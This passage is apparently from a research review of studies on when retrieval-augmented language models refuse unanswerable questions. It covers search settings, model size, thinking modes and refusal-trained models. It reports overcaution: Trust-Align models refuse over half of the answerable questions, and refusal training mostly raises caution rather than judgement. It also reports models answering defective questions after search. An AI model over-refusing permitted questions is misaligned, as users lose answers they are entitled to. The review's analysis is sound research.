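| One search, 5 passages | 52.4% | 2.0% | 70.4% |
| One search, 10 passages | 49.9% | 1.4% | 72.2% |
| Up to three searches, up to 15 passages | 43.7% | 1.5% | 71.4% |

More passages meant fewer refusals of both kinds, though Qwen3 32B refused as often with ten passages as with one. One search with ten passages was about as accurate as repeated searching and produced correct refusals six points more often, so the amount of text probably isn't the whole explanation. However, repeated searching can retrieve five more passages than the longest single search. It also changes the queries and makes the model assess its evidence before answering, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

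Better search tools had a similar effect. The default search matches on both keywords and meaning. Adding one model to rewrite the query and another to reorder the results lowered the average correct-refusal rate of 12 models from 54.7% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%. Refusals fell for all 12 models, though few of the changes were statistically significant for individual models.

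Plain keyword search gave the most correct refusals, 59.4%, but the lowest accuracy, about 66%. For Gemma 4 31B, it raised correct refusals from 82.7% to 90.0%, but false refusals, inferred from the published scores, also rose from about 4% to about 11%, so the model was no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Keyword search probably missed the needed passage more often, which would make some of those false refusals reasonable given what the model saw.

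### Size and thinking

Larger models answered more accurately but did not refuse correctly more often. Among 20 open models, the correlation between total size and accuracy was 0.60, while the correlation between size and correct refusals was −0.24, which is not significant. With so few models, the 95% interval for the refusal correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.2, so a strong benefit from size is unlikely but a moderate harm is possible.

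The differences between individual models were far larger. With one search, correct-refusal rates ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking, which also refused 21.3% of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B without thinking had the best balance, with 83.3% correct refusals and 4.3% false refusals, but it had also been used to check the questions.

Thinking lowered correct refusals by an average of 14 points when models had no passages, and more than half of the lost refusals became premise denials. With one search, the average change was only −0.9 points, because the six Qwen3 models refused 11.6 points more often with thinking and the other seven models refused 11.6 points less often.

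### Do models trained to refuse judge evidence better?

Thakur and colleagues also tested three small models that other researchers had trained to refuse. Two come from the Trust-Align project of Song and colleagues, who trained models to answer only from retrieved documents. The third comes from *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), which used reinforcement learning. On an answerable question, the model earned 1 point for a correct answer, earned 0 for a wrong one and lost 1 for refusing. On an unanswerable question, it earned 0.3 for refusing and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. It earned a separate point for using the right format.

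The table compares each model with the Qwen2.5 model it started from, after one search. The false-refusal rates of the two original models with the standard prompt are estimates based on their accuracy.

| Model | Correct-refusal rate | False-refusal rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | About 2% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | About 4% | 57.9% |
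| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | Not given |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 44.9% |

Training could make a model better at telling whether the evidence supports an answer, so that it refuses more unanswerable questions without refusing more answerable ones. Or it could make the model more cautious, as raising a confidence threshold would, so that it refuses more of both without getting better at telling the two apart.

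Trust-Align training seems mostly to have raised the model's threshold for answering. The 3B version refused 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The original model, Qwen2.5 3B, scored 43.2% on those 395 and 49.1% on all 700, so the refused questions were only somewhat harder than average. When Trust-Align 3B did answer, its accuracy was 52.2%, about the same as the original model's. If it had mainly refused questions it would have got wrong, its remaining answers would have been much more accurate.

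The refusals were still better targeted than random ones. Randomly replacing the original model's replies with refusals until it refused 56.4% of answerable questions would have given a correct-refusal rate of about 71%, compared with the actual 89.3%. DeclineCraft also lets models answer from memory, unlike Trust-Align's training. But the default search returned the intended passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so a policy of answering only from retrieved passages would justify few of the false refusals.

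Abstain-R1 is a less clear case. Its training probably improved its judgement somewhat, because it refused 12.0 points more of the unanswerable questions than its starting model did under the same prompt, and only 2.8 points more of the answerable ones. However, the prompt alone accounts for most of the rise from 35.7%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 too only moved along the trade-off between correct and false refusals, but they base this on a comparison with an unrelated commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the same correct-refusal rate and fewer false refusals.

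### Questions that no search could answer

A newer copy of the encyclopedia would supply the facts missing in DeclineCraft. Two other studies use questions that are themselves defective, because they have a false premise, leave out a necessary detail or ask for something nobody knows. Searching can't find answers to these questions and can at best expose their defects.

In *Over-Searching*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested nine models on their 1,188 matched questions, with and without a search tool that each model could use up to ten times. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct refusals on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%, according to the published averages. The paper reports these effects as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes, not percentage points.

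The nine individual rates without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%, so the drop with search is smaller than it appears, at 5.9 points. More than half of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by an average of 2.5 points. Instructing six models with search to consider refusing raised their average rate from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The prompt change therefore had a larger effect on most models than access to search did.

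A second experiment is better evidence about the effect of searching more. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues raised the number of searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make from 0 to 19. Its correct-refusal rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches.

Xie, Sun and colleagues built HopRefusalBench by attaching questions with such defects to chains of linked Wikipedia pages, which gave 889 questions with two to five steps each. The defect can come at the start, middle or end of the chain. In a sample of 89 questions, 80 passed a manual check. They tested ten models on every question, first without search and then with up to eight searches, and counted a refusal as correct only if it gave the intended reason.

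Qwen3.5-397B had the best result with search, at 42.9%. The other nine models did worse with search than without it. The table shows six of the ten models, with arrows from each model's result without search to its result with search.

| Model | Correct refusals | Answered as if the question were valid | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% → 42.9% | 52.9% → 50.6% | 4.6% |
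| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.5% → 29.5% | 59.3% → 59.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% → 25.2% | 68.8% → 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% → 26.8% | 47.4% → 46.7% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% → 17.0% | 64.2% → 35.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% → 16.2% | 47.2% → 26.1% | 54.8% |

Xie, Sun and colleagues report that search overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of each model's correct refusals and corrected only 4.2% to 16.9% of its failures. These percentages have different denominators, which exaggerates the contrast. GPT-5.4 refused correctly on about 253 questions without search. Search overturned 36.4% of these, or 92, and corrected 9.9% of the other 636, or 63. Overall, GPT-5.4 refused correctly on 29 fewer of the 889 questions with search than without it.

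Some refusals might also have changed without any search. Each model answered each question once per condition, so the results don't show how many replies would differ between two identical runs.

The scoring of models that ran out of searches is a larger problem for interpreting the results. If a model used all eight searches without replying, the researchers counted any earlier correct refusal as overturned and did not ask for a final answer. Such a model failed to stop searching, but it did not give the user an unsupported answer. In fact, eight of the ten models answered defective questions less often with search than without it.

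The rate of correct refusals changed by only −3.3, −3.0 and +1.5 points for the three models that seldom failed to finish. For the other seven, correct refusals average 33% of the runs that ended in a reply, the same as their average without search. The unfinished runs may have involved harder questions, so this doesn't prove that search was harmless, but it suggests that much of the reported drop came from models failing to finish.

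That problem also occurs with sound questions. In tests by Pagadala and colleagues, the model Nemotron used up its 20 rounds and returned nothing in 19 of 51 runs, although the decisive passage was in its context from the start.

HopRefusalBench contains clearer signs of bad judgement. All ten models refused questions with false premises most often and underspecified questions least often, and none was correct on more than 11.6% of the underspecified ones. GPT-5.4 correctly refused 38.5% of questions with the defect in the last step, but only 7.8% of those with it in the middle, where the later steps give the model a reason to continue. When retrieved documents had already exposed the defect, models still searched further and answered in 15.8% to 42.4% of cases.

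### A search that visibly fails

Zeng and colleagues found a case in which the right kind of search increased refusals. They compared two systems on the 1,200 questions whose supporting passages they had deleted from the collection. Both systems used Qwen3.5-Plus and could search up to eight times. One sent ordinary phrases to a search engine that matched both keywords and meaning. The other wrote Boolean keyword queries that could require an exact phrase, combine terms with AND or OR, and exclude misleading terms with NOT.

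| | Combined search | Logical keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| Answered wrongly | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| Answered correctly despite the deletion | 10.5% | 9.0% |

Logical search led to more refusals on all three datasets, and the difference is too large to be chance given the number of questions. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to how visible a failed search is. A logical query that requires a particular name can return nothing, and several empty results suggest that the evidence is absent. A search by meaning always returns its nearest matches, so the model keeps receiving passages that look promising.

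The paper does not test this explanation separately or report a false-refusal rate. On a very large, intact Wikipedia collection, logical search and combined search were almost equally accurate (71.7% and 71.6%). On smaller intact collections, logical search was less accurate than combined search (78.4% compared with 80.7%), and unnecessary refusals could explain some of that gap.

Both systems refused far more often than most models in DeclineCraft, even after several searches. The type of question may explain this. Zeng and colleagues asked about people and works that the model had probably heard of, so it had little reason to deny that they existed. In DeclineCraft, the Qwen3.5 models often denied the premise when an item was unfamiliar.

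### Why do the results disagree?

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. DeclineCraft and HopRefusalBench both compare search with no search, but their results point in opposite directions, probably because documents help expose the problem in some questions more than in others. A question about who won the 2030 World Cup is clearly flawed as written, so passages about football add little and may distract the model. A question about copper horse armor looks normal, and the model's best clue that something is missing is a page that lists four other kinds of horse armor. The DeclineCraft prompt also told models to refuse if they lacked the answer, while the HopRefusalBench prompt did not.

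Both of Zeng and colleagues' systems searched repeatedly, so their result concerns what each search returns rather than the effect of searching more. It is compatible with the finding that additional searches reduce refusals.

Models seem to refuse less when their passages come closer to an answer, which would explain most of the evidence. Further searches, rewritten queries and reordered results all tend to bring in such passages. In *Over-Searching*, models refused 16–20% of unanswerable questions when every retrieved document seemed to support an answer, and 89–99% when every document indicated that there was none. That comparison is weak on its own because the two groups contain different questions. When the researchers added ten documents per question saying that the question had no answer, refusals rose by only 3.6 points, although the search may seldom have returned those documents.

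The test by Pagadala and colleagues is better controlled because their models could not search. They gave the models passages of similar total length that were either only on the topic or came partly from relevant documents without the answer. With the partly relevant passages, refusals fell from 57.8% to 42.6% for Gemma 4 31B, from 41.8% to 27.9% for Qwen3.5 and from 31.9% to 21.2% for GPT-OSS 120B. Searching again cannot explain this fall, but most of these runs also included a planted wrong answer, and some of the passages may have allowed a correct inference.

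The same explanation could account for part of the logical-search result. In DeclineCraft, models refused more often with keyword search than with the combined search, even though keyword search always returned five passages and so never visibly failed. Less tempting passages may therefore have increased refusals in both studies, and visible search failures may have increased them further in the logical-search study.

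None of these designs separates the two causes. An experiment could separate them by keeping the number of searches and the amount of text constant, and varying only whether a failed search returns near misses or an explicit message that nothing matched. It would also need to include answerable questions, to show whether the message improves the model's judgement or only makes it refuse more often.
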